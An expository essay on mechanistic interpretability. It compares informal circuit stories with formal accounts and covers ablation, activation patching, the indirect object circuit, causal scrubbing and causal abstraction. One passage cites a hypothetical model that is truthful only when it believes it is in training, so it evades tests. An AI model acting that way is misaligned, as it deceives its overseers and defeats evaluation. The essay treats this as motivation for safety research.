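# Informal and formal accounts of how a neural network works

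## What it means to explain how a network works

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the constants by adjusting them in small steps until the outputs are right on many examples. As a result, nobody has written down how the finished network does its job. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

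The field produces mechanistic accounts, which explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and how they interact. Most of these accounts are informal. Researchers state them in words or diagrams, with no fixed rule for deciding how good they are. A formal account is a mechanistic account in a form that an algorithm can use to derive a bound or an estimate. The main advocate of formal accounts is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that the explanation of a network might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, so long as an algorithm can use it.

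### Weights, activations and layers

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a constant called a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, and researchers say a neuron "fires" on an input when its activation is well above zero. The weights are fixed after training, while activations depend on the input. A common choice for the function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −3 has activation 2 on the inputs (1, 0) and activation 0 on the inputs (1, 1), where the sum is 2 − 3 = −1.

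Neurons stand in layers, and in the plainest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron in a layer receives the activations of all neurons in the layer before. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. With two of them, the definition that Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use comes to

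M(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁ x)),

where x is a list of n numbers and each W is an n-by-n grid of weights. (Many networks also add a constant, a bias, to each neuron's sum.) One size of network in their experiments has four hidden layers of 256 neurons. That makes five grids and 327,680 weights, which is tiny by current standards.

Without the ReLUs, the grids would multiply out into a single grid, and the network could compute only weighted sums of its inputs. With them, even two hidden neurons can do more, such as computing the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The complete mechanistic account is that one neuron passes on positive inputs, the other flips the sign of negative ones, and they are never both active. Nobody can go through the larger network case by case like this, because its 1,024 hidden neurons can each be on or off, which allows up to 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations.

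Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and updates these lists over many layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and usually an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the lists instead of replacing them. The network then uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

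### Features, circuits and replacement networks

An account of how a network works needs larger units than single multiplications. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the field much of its vocabulary. Its basic unit is the feature, a quantity that depends on the input and that the network represents as a weighted sum of neurons in one layer, often just a single neuron. In an image model, a feature might respond to edges or to floppy ears. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to whoever proposes it, carries out a particular behaviour, but some definitions are stricter than others. For Olah and colleagues, a circuit is any set of features together with the weights between them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka require the smallest such set that is responsible for a given task, so calling something a circuit in their sense implies that the rest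 of the network doesn't matter for that task.

Single neurons often make poor features. Olah and colleagues describe one in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can read separately. They suggest the cause is superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons and so fits in more features than it has neurons. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, so the features interfere little as long as they rarely occur together. In InceptionV1, they found a clean car detector whose signal was spread in the next layer across neurons that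 mostly respond to dogs.

One response is to build a replacement network: a second, more readable network trained to imitate part of the first. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder. Write a for the list of n activations in some layer. The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(E a + b) and â = D f + c,

where f has m entries, usually several times as many as a. Training chooses the grids E and D and the constants b and c to keep

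‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

small on average. The first term penalises a bad copy of the activations. The second penalises every entry of f that is above zero, so that only a few are active on any one input, and the number λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Researchers then treat each entry of f as a candidate feature and look for a description that fits the inputs on which it is active. A transcoder has much the same form, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, and so it imitates a step of computation and not only a set of activations.

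The replacement network never matches the original perfectly, so an account of it describes the original only up to the difference a − â. Even a small difference can affect what the later layers do. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an account matches the computation the network performs.

### An example: from early curves to late curves

InceptionV1 classifies photographs. Like most image models of its time, it uses convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so each neuron has an activation at each position. In one of its earlier layers, Olah and colleagues found a family of neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Simpler curve detectors feed into these neurons. A five-by-five grid of 25 weights connects a simpler detector to a later one with the same orientation.

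The large positive weights in that grid lie along an arc shaped like the curve the late neuron responds to, and the weights around the arc are small and negative or close to zero. At each position, the late neuron's sum includes the early detector's activation at 25 nearby points, each multiplied by the weight for that point. A curve of the right orientation activates the early detector at several points along the arc, and these activations are multiplied by positive weights, so they raise the sum. A stray fragment elsewhere adds almost nothing because the activation it causes is multiplied by a weight near zero. Early detectors for the opposite orientation connect through negative weights, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the sum. The same pattern, rotated, links the other members of the family. This is the basis for the story that a late curve detector fires where early curve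 detectors of its own orientation fire along an arc.

Compared with other such stories, this one has good support. When the researchers optimised an image to make a late detector fire, they got curves. The photographs that excite it most contain curves in the expected orientation, and when the researchers rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and its neighbour in the family started. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) also set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their reading of the mechanism. Its curve neurons behaved approximately like InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations. So the algorithm in the story is enough to produce roughly the right behaviour, though InceptionV1 may do other things as well.

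Olah and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their explanation. They did not know what the many smaller weights leading into the late detectors were for. Their 25 weights merge two successive steps of the network into one, ignoring the ReLU between them. They also said that some rare kind of image might activate the neurons for another reason.

A more basic gap concerns the neurons left out of the circuit diagram. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a hypothetical "anti-early curve detector" in the same layer, which fires whenever the early detector does and connects to the late neuron with exactly opposite weights. If the early detector adds 4 to the late neuron's sum, this neuron subtracts 4, so the two cancel. The original 25 weights would be unchanged. The photographs show that the late neuron fires on curves, so the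 effect isn't always cancelled. But it could be cancelled on some kind of image that nobody has tried, and nobody has shown from the weights that no other neuron cancels it. ARC considers it reasonable to assume there is no such neuron until somebody points one out, but the diagram doesn't include this assumption, and a reader can't tell how much the explanation depends on it.

### What to ask of an account

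Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a full record of the arithmetic any network performs on an input x is a formal proof that it outputs y on x. They call this the straightforward explanation and judge it a poor one because it is neither concise nor illuminating. It also covers only a single input, on which the network has already been run.

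The inputs that matter most for AI safety are those nobody has tried. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that as long as we don't know why a network works, we can't tell which changes in its inputs would make it stop working. One of his examples is a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training, and so would pass any test it mistook for training. Tests can also miss rare failures that involve no deception. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has about a 99.9% chance of finding no failures, but a service that handles a billion requests will have one on average. ARC's hope, described in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is to work out from the learned algorithm how often a model would do something unacceptable, even when no sample has shown it doing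 so.

An account that people will rely on should make a definite claim and give a fixed procedure for checking it, one that produces the same verdict whoever carries it out. It should also have a numerical measure of quality, so that two accounts of the same behaviour can be compared. The curve detector account doesn't meet the first requirement, because it holds that late detectors get their behaviour *mainly* from early ones without defining "mainly". A more precise version, which an experiment could refute, is that the late neuron's response to a stated set of drawn curves changes by less than a tenth when every incoming weight except those from the early detectors is set to zero.

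*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, gives another list of requirements. It ranks simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary highest, and lets researchers weigh such virtues differently according to their purpose. This is sensible advice for choosing what to work on, but two people who weigh the virtues differently may never agree about the same account. Olah and colleagues noted in 2020 that the field had no shared way to evaluate its results. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* still found "lingering philosophical confusion" over what "explanation" means.

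The table compares four kinds of account against the three demands. An intervention test changes or removes internal activations and checks whether behaviour changes as the account predicts. A heuristic explanation is a formal argument that assumes there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out.

| Kind of account | Definite claim? | Fixed way to check it? | Quality as a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
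| Story | Seldom | No; readers judge for themselves | No |
| Story tested by intervention | Yes, about the result of each experiment | In part; researchers choose what to change and how | Yes, but it depends on those choices |
| Proof | Yes, a bound that allows for every input in its scope | Yes, a proof checker accepts or rejects it | Yes, the tightness of the bound and the cost of checking |
| Heuristic explanation | Yes, an estimate that new information can overturn | Yes, where an algorithm exists to turn the explanation into the estimate | Yes, bits of surprise or the error of the estimate |

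The imagined anti-detector shows how the rows of the table differ. The story does not mention it. An intervention test would expose it if the experiment included an image on which it matters. A proof about the late neuron would have to rule it out, along with every other interaction that could invalidate the bound. A heuristic explanation would give an estimate based on the assumption that it is absent, and that estimate would change once someone found it. The condition in the last row is a serious one, however, because *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes as hypothetical the general-purpose algorithm that would read such explanations.

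Not everyone in the field accepts that accounts should take this form. In the discussion under *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician turned interpretability researcher, objected that ARC had not shown why a formal theory of explanation should improve on what he called "story-centric" methods. He expected understanding to grow through ideas suited to each phenomenon. Jacob Hilton of ARC said this was probably the best critique of the agenda he had read and acknowledged that his reply did not fully rebut it. He was fairly confident only in the weakest version of ARC's position, that researchers should look for something mathematical, and much less sure that independence assumptions are the right mathematics.

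## Why informal accounts are hard to check

The complaint against informal accounts is more than that they are vaguely worded. It is an argument in four steps:

1. An account in words doesn't fix an exact prediction.
2. To test it, a researcher has to make choices that the account leaves open.
3. The verdict depends on those choices.
4. Even once the choices are fixed, several incompatible accounts can pass the same test.

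If all four hold, passing a test is only weak evidence that an account is right. Researchers in the field share at least part of this worry. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, says that most studies use ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundations, which makes it difficult to measure progress or compare techniques. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the non-profit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, adds that people judging a result have to understand both the account and the behaviour deeply, and then rely on their own judgement. Doing this for every result would be difficult if there were thousands of them.

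### Ablation and patching

The simplest intervention test is ablation, which removes one part's contribution. The researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites the chosen part's activation, and lets the later layers run as usual. The new value can be zero (zero ablation), the part's average activation over some set of inputs (mean ablation), or its activation on another random input (resampling ablation). If the output hardly changes, the part seems not to matter for the behaviour.

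Zero, mean and resample ablation can disagree even in a tiny network. Suppose a neuron h outputs 5 on every input, and the next neuron computes ReLU(h − x), where x is a number between 0 and 4. The network then computes 5 − x. Setting h to zero turns this into ReLU(−x), which is 0 for every x. Replacing h with its mean, or with its value on another input, changes nothing, because both are 5. So h looks essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under the other two. Both results are correct, because the output depends on h being 5, but h carries no information about the input.

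Mean ablation can set a neuron to a value it never normally takes. If a neuron outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, its mean is 5. The later layers then receive a value that never occurred in training, so their response may be poor evidence of how the network normally works. Resampling would give them a 0 or a 10, and would break only the link between the value and the current input. Redwood Research prefers resampling mainly for this reason.

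Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. It needs two prompts, a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one, which are alike except for the detail under study. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the network on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one part, k, with the one saved from the clean run.
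4. Compute Δ(k) = F(patched run) − F(corrupted run), where F measures how strongly the network prefers the answer that is right for the clean prompt.

A large Δ(k) suggests that k carries information the behaviour depends on. Researchers also patch in the other direction, putting corrupted activations into a clean run, and this can lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose either of two parts of a network is enough to produce the right output. Restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, so both appear decisive. They appear useless when researchers corrupt one at a time in a clean run, because the other still produces the right output.

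### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that researchers have tested most in a language model. The circuit is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A head is a unit in the attention part of a layer that picks out certain positions in the text and copies information from them. The model's task was to finish sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary.

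Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score the network gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

In their account, the model finds all the names in the sentence, removes any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Three groups of heads mainly carry out these steps. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence, where they make the name mover heads attend less to John. The name mover heads then attend to Mary and copy that name to the output. The full circuit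 has 26 heads in seven groups, including some that make the right answer less likely.

This account is unusually detailed for an informal one, but its three steps still leave important things open. "Remove any name that appears twice" could mean that the model avoids the name John wherever it occurs, or that it avoids the position where John first stood. Wang and colleagues tested these two readings with prompts in which the name signal and the position signal pointed to different names. Both signals affected the result, and position mattered more, which a reader could not have predicted from the three steps alone.

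The paper also tests passages in which both names appear twice, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the milk away. The three steps would remove both names and leave nothing to output. The model still produces an output, but its average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it gave the wrong name the higher logit 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence repeated John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

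This experiment is also the best reply to the first step of the complaint. The researchers used the account to find a real weakness in the model, and the control shows that extra text alone doesn't cause it. An account can be useful without giving exact numbers, as many explanations in biology are. Wang and colleagues concede, though, that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. The account also did not predict that the model would still get most of these passages right.

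A defender can also say that the real account is the diagram of 26 heads, not the three-step summary. The diagram does support a quantitative test. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template but with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The averages keep the information that a name should come next but not which name. With these replacements, the logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. People usually quote this figure as the circuit's faithfulness.

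The 87% is easy to overinterpret because it describes the 26 heads together with a large part of the network that the account doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running, and the model can't do the task at all with every MLP after the first knocked out.

A second finding shows how ablation can mislead. Knocking out all the name mover heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over their function. Someone who started with this experiment might well have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, although they perform most of the final step in the intact model.

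### How the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, went back to this circuit and others to find out how much the scores owe to the procedure. They list six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make:

- how finely to divide the model (whole layers, heads or single neurons);
- whether to ablate a part's whole output or only its connections to particular later parts;
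- what value to put in;
- whether to ablate at all positions in the text or only at some;
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

The measure of performance is a seventh choice. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

For the indirect object circuit, the choices greatly changed the result. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating only at specific ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit puts the right name further ahead of the wrong one than the full model does, so the parts left out must have been reducing that lead. A score below 0% means that the circuit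 puts the wrong name ahead. Perhaps most awkwardly, the version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gives substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

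The example also shows how an average can hide large errors. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can look faithful on average while matching the model on few of them. These were all prompts of the kind the circuit was built to explain. Paraphrasing a prompt can cause further problems, such as a replacement network losing its features.

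Even a correct circuit may not get a high score on every test, because whether a connection belongs to the circuit can depend on the test. Miller and colleagues showed this on transformers whose correct circuits are known, because a tool called Tracr had compiled a short program into their weights. One program outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. A certain connection in that model supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input, like the output of the neuron that always outputs 5. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which replaces that information with an identical copy.

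An earlier study counted this connection as part of the true circuit and gave three automatic search methods lower scores for missing it. But those methods relied on resampling or approximations to it. When Miller and colleagues had all three search over connections and graded them against the circuit that resampling implies, the methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

The same paper offers a reply to the second and third steps of the complaint. The variation in scores isn't arbitrary, because different ablations suit different questions. A researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next should use zero ablation. Mean ablation is the right choice for someone who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name. If the account specifies connections, the test should ablate connections. These considerations settle some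 of the choices, and an author can state the question beforehand, but Miller and colleagues say that for other choices there is often no clearly correct method. I would therefore accept a weaker form of the third step, that a faithfulness score describes a circuit together with a procedure and is not very informative when quoted without the procedure.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research wanted to derive the test from the account itself so that the researcher would not make these choices. Its method, causal scrubbing, requires the researcher to write the account as a small diagram of computations and say which part of the network corresponds to each step. A fixed algorithm then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the account is correct.

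Suppose a network receives three numbers. According to the account, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D combines their results to determine whether at least one is. The third number and part C are not supposed to matter. If the account is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs. C's activation can be replaced with its activation on any input.

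The full algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that the account mentions, it picks a random input from the data set that agrees with the original on the property the part is supposed to compute. It then treats the parts feeding into that one in the same way, with fresh random inputs. For parts the account calls unimportant, it picks an input without any restriction. All the replacements happen in the same run, and the result is a single number for the whole account:

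recovered performance = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model).

Here L is the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training is meant to reduce. L_model is the loss of the original network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_shuffled is the loss when the network's outputs are randomly matched with the wrong inputs. An account that preserves the behaviour perfectly scores 100%.

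Redwood Research tried this on an existing account of a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the account, two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equally many of each kind, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. With a more detailed claim added about how the first two heads get their information, the account recovered 88% of the performance. With a detailed claim about the third head instead, it recovered 84%, and with all the details together, 72%. Adding detail to the account allowed more replacements, which exposed more of its errors.

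It is hard to say whether 72% is good. The loss was 0.0003 for the untouched model, 4.30 after shuffling and 1.22 after scrubbing. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. That program would score 87% on the same scale, well above the full account. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the scrubbed model still answers with great confidence, so each error adds a lot to its loss. Its answers were correct 82% of the time, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The account therefore captures something real about the model, but the recovered-performance figure is a poor measure of how much.

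The method was more clearly useful on induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. In the usual account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses the marks to find the earlier A and copy what followed. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers then let the later head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added some further paths, which raised the figure to 86%. A simple ablation might never have revealed how much the usual account left out.

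Variengien, who helped find the indirect object circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing too. The scrubbed model kept 22% of the original logit difference, with a spread of 64 percentage points, compared with 87% in the first test. The two figures measure different claims, because the new test also specified which paths between the heads mattered. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths also matter and nobody knows how to describe them briefly.

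Causal scrubbing can also accept wrong accounts. If two properties always occur together in the data, it can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other. It can also overrate an account that leaves out parts working against the behaviour, like the heads in GPT-2 small that make the correct name less likely. In response, Redwood Research treats accounts of networks as arguments that later arguments can overturn, a view it took from ARC's work on heuristic explanations. It suggested letting an adversary add whichever details change an account's score most.

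One of the method's creators became less hopeful, and a few months after publication he wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review he said that the results were part of why the team stopped working on interpretability, and that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model. He now thinks researchers should judge their methods by whether they help with some practical task. Another researcher replied that accounts of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had scored quite well when he scrubbed them, so scores need not be low, at least for toy models.

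### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a related way to make an account precise. The account consists of an algorithm with named intermediate variables and an alignment that maps each variable to the network activations that hold it. To test the account, researchers swap a variable's value between two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network, then check whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

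Stanford NLP Group's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* applies this to the language model Alpaca and the simple task of saying whether an amount lies between a lower and an upper bound. One possible algorithm computes two variables, "the amount is at least the lower bound" and "the amount is at most the upper bound", and answers yes if both are true. Suppose somebody claims that certain activations hold the first variable. Take two inputs for which the right answer is no. The base input has bounds 3 and 8 and amount 2, so the first variable is false and the second is true. The source input has bounds 1 and 4 and amount 6, so the first variable is true and the second is false.

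Copying the first variable from the source into the base makes both variables true, so the algorithm outputs yes. The claim therefore predicts something much more specific than "this part matters", namely that copying the corresponding activations should make the network output yes too, even though it outputs no for each input on its own. If those activations held the finished answer instead, the network would still output no.

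The swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's, so 100% means the two agreed on every pair of inputs tested. The Stanford NLP Group compared four algorithms that could not be distinguished by their ordinary outputs, because all four solve the bounds task perfectly.

The alignment is the weak point. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers using the basic method must work out which alignments to test, and may miss a structure if they test the wrong ones. The work on Alpaca avoids this by training a procedure to find the alignment, then measures accuracy on inputs held back from that training. But searching makes it easier to find an alignment by luck, and how easy depends on the kinds of alignment the search can consider.

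### Several accounts, one network

The last step of the complaint is that incompatible accounts can pass the same test. A network with four hidden neurons is enough to show how. It takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. Let

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b), h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1),

and let the output be ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄), where anything above ¼ counts as yes. The full network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

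If we keep only h₁ and h₂ and set the other hidden neurons to zero, the output is ½ or 0, and every answer is still right. The natural account is then that the network checks whether either input is larger than the other. If we keep only h₃ and h₄ instead, every answer is right again, but the account is that the network counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two. Six of the 16 possible subsets of the hidden neurons give perfect answers. Looking for the smallest circuit doesn't settle which account is right, because two of the six have no neuron that can be removed without causing errors. The network does both things at once, so either account alone is incomplete.

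In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions like this one so that they could list every candidate explanation instead of searching for a good one. They tried both of the field's usual strategies, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting from an algorithm and then looking for activations that implement it. Neither gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit it in different places.

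Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small when they compared their circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of their proposed circuit was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit therefore scores better on faithfulness, even though it is less complete.

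The researchers had a better test, called completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. In the four-neuron network, the first account would fail this test because removing h₁ and h₂ leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full network still answers correctly. The simpler circuit in GPT-2 small also did much worse than the model when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But there are exponentially many sets to try. When the researchers searched for the most damaging ones, they found gaps of up to 3.09 for their own circuit, nearly as large as the model's logit difference of 3.56, and similarly large gaps for the simpler circuit.

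Some other published circuits also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. The paper applies these tests to six circuits from the literature. In two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

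Sometimes the competing accounts come from different research teams. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same kind of network works. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared.

For causal abstraction, the problem gets worse as more complicated alignments between activations and variables are allowed. Most studies allow only linear alignments, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the alignment can be any function. Roughly speaking, if different inputs produce different activations, a complicated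 enough alignment can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input, assigns the values the algorithm would have, and after each swap picks activations that happen to lead the rest of the network to the required answer.

They also showed this in practice with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the indirect object task at all. They still reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on the task, because the alignment performed the computation that the account attributed to the network.

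Going back to linear alignments blocks this trick, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which is part of what researchers would like to find out. Without that assumption, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity in the alignment a gain in accuracy is worth. (Grading explanations in bits is one proposal for putting both on a single scale.)

The best reply is that an account may not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues suggest that it could be enough for an explanation to predict what the network does and help people control it. This is reasonable when the accounts agree about everything we care about. But the two accounts of the four-neuron network disagree about what happens if h₁ fails. Accounts that agree on every tested input may also disagree on untested ones, which are the reason for wanting an account.

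### Whether better practice would be enough

A defender of informal accounts could accept most of this evidence and still reject ARC's conclusion. Interpretability researchers found most of these problems themselves, using the field's ordinary tools, so perhaps the field needs better habits rather than a different kind of explanation.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time, and where the lessons gradually turn into guidelines that an auditor could apply. They also want tools that trace each claim back to the evidence and assumptions it depends on. They respond to the objection that practical success is proof enough by arguing that somebody still has to define success and show that the test cases resemble real use.

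A first example is a ten-item checklist for anyone claiming to have found a minimal circuit. The items include whether the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, whether the result holds on new data, and whether the method gives a worse result on a meaningless baseline, as it should. A toy write-up of the indirect object circuit passed eight of the ten. It failed the items on repeating the analysis from different random starting points and on exploring ties when pruning. A tie occurs when removing either of two parts would do equally little harm, so an arbitrary choice between them may change the final circuit. Both items help determine whether another circuit would have done just as well.

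Such a checklist would address much of the complaint. If all researchers reported the same ablations, and how much the score changed under others, readers could compare results and would see that the 87% depends on the ablation as well as the circuit. A baseline with random weights would have revealed the problem with the perfect score that Sutter and colleagues produced. Searching for rival circuits would at least show how many there are in small cases.

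But the tool that applies the checklist is a language model that searches the write-up for evidence of each item. It doesn't rerun experiments, so a paper can pass by describing a flawed one clearly. Lan and colleagues give an imaginary case in which auditors do repeat the work. The original researchers measured only the probability that a medical model gave to the label "urgent". When the auditors compare that label's score with the alternative's, several components that looked important turn out to have little or no effect. Auditors need to understand the method to notice this. The proposal includes a warning against treating a pass as proof of quality.

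Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard for evaluating informal accounts either. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, another survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a framework with five dimensions of evaluation, but still list evaluation and benchmarking among the open problems. A shared standard would make informal accounts easier to compare and bad ones easier to catch, though a score on sampled prompts would still guarantee nothing about other prompts. Wang and colleagues found the worst gaps in the indirect object circuit only when they searched for them.

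## Why human-readable accounts may not scale

The indirect object circuit covers one narrow task in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. The largest current models have thousands of times as many weights, and people often say that informal accounts "won't scale" to them. This can mean three different things:

- A large network has more parts than people can read.
- The parts interact, so small errors in the account of each part may add up to a large error about the whole.
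- Some of the mechanism may have no short description that a person could follow.

Too many parts, accumulated errors and the lack of a short description are problems that can occur separately. A telephone directory has too many entries to read in an evening, but each entry is simple, and a misprint in one doesn't affect the rest. A trained network with only 432 parameters has far fewer parts, but ARC's researchers could not fully explain it. AI agents can now do much of the reading, which helps a great deal with the number of parts, less with accumulated errors, and hardly at all if no short description exists.

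### Too many parts to read

Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, or about 1.6 million in total. Someone who spent ten minutes on each neuron and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 137 years to examine them all.

Early attempts to give this job to a language model had poor results. As Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, a project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now works at the AI company Goodfire, where Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Their model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. They tested the descriptions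 in three ways:

- **Detection.** A second model, given only the description, had to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

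The synthesis result is the most impressive because the new text goes beyond the examples the agents worked from. Detection is an easier test, since random text seldom resembles the text a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In a thousand ordinary passages, the judge will probably find the one where the neuron fires, but it will also wrongly flag about 50 others.

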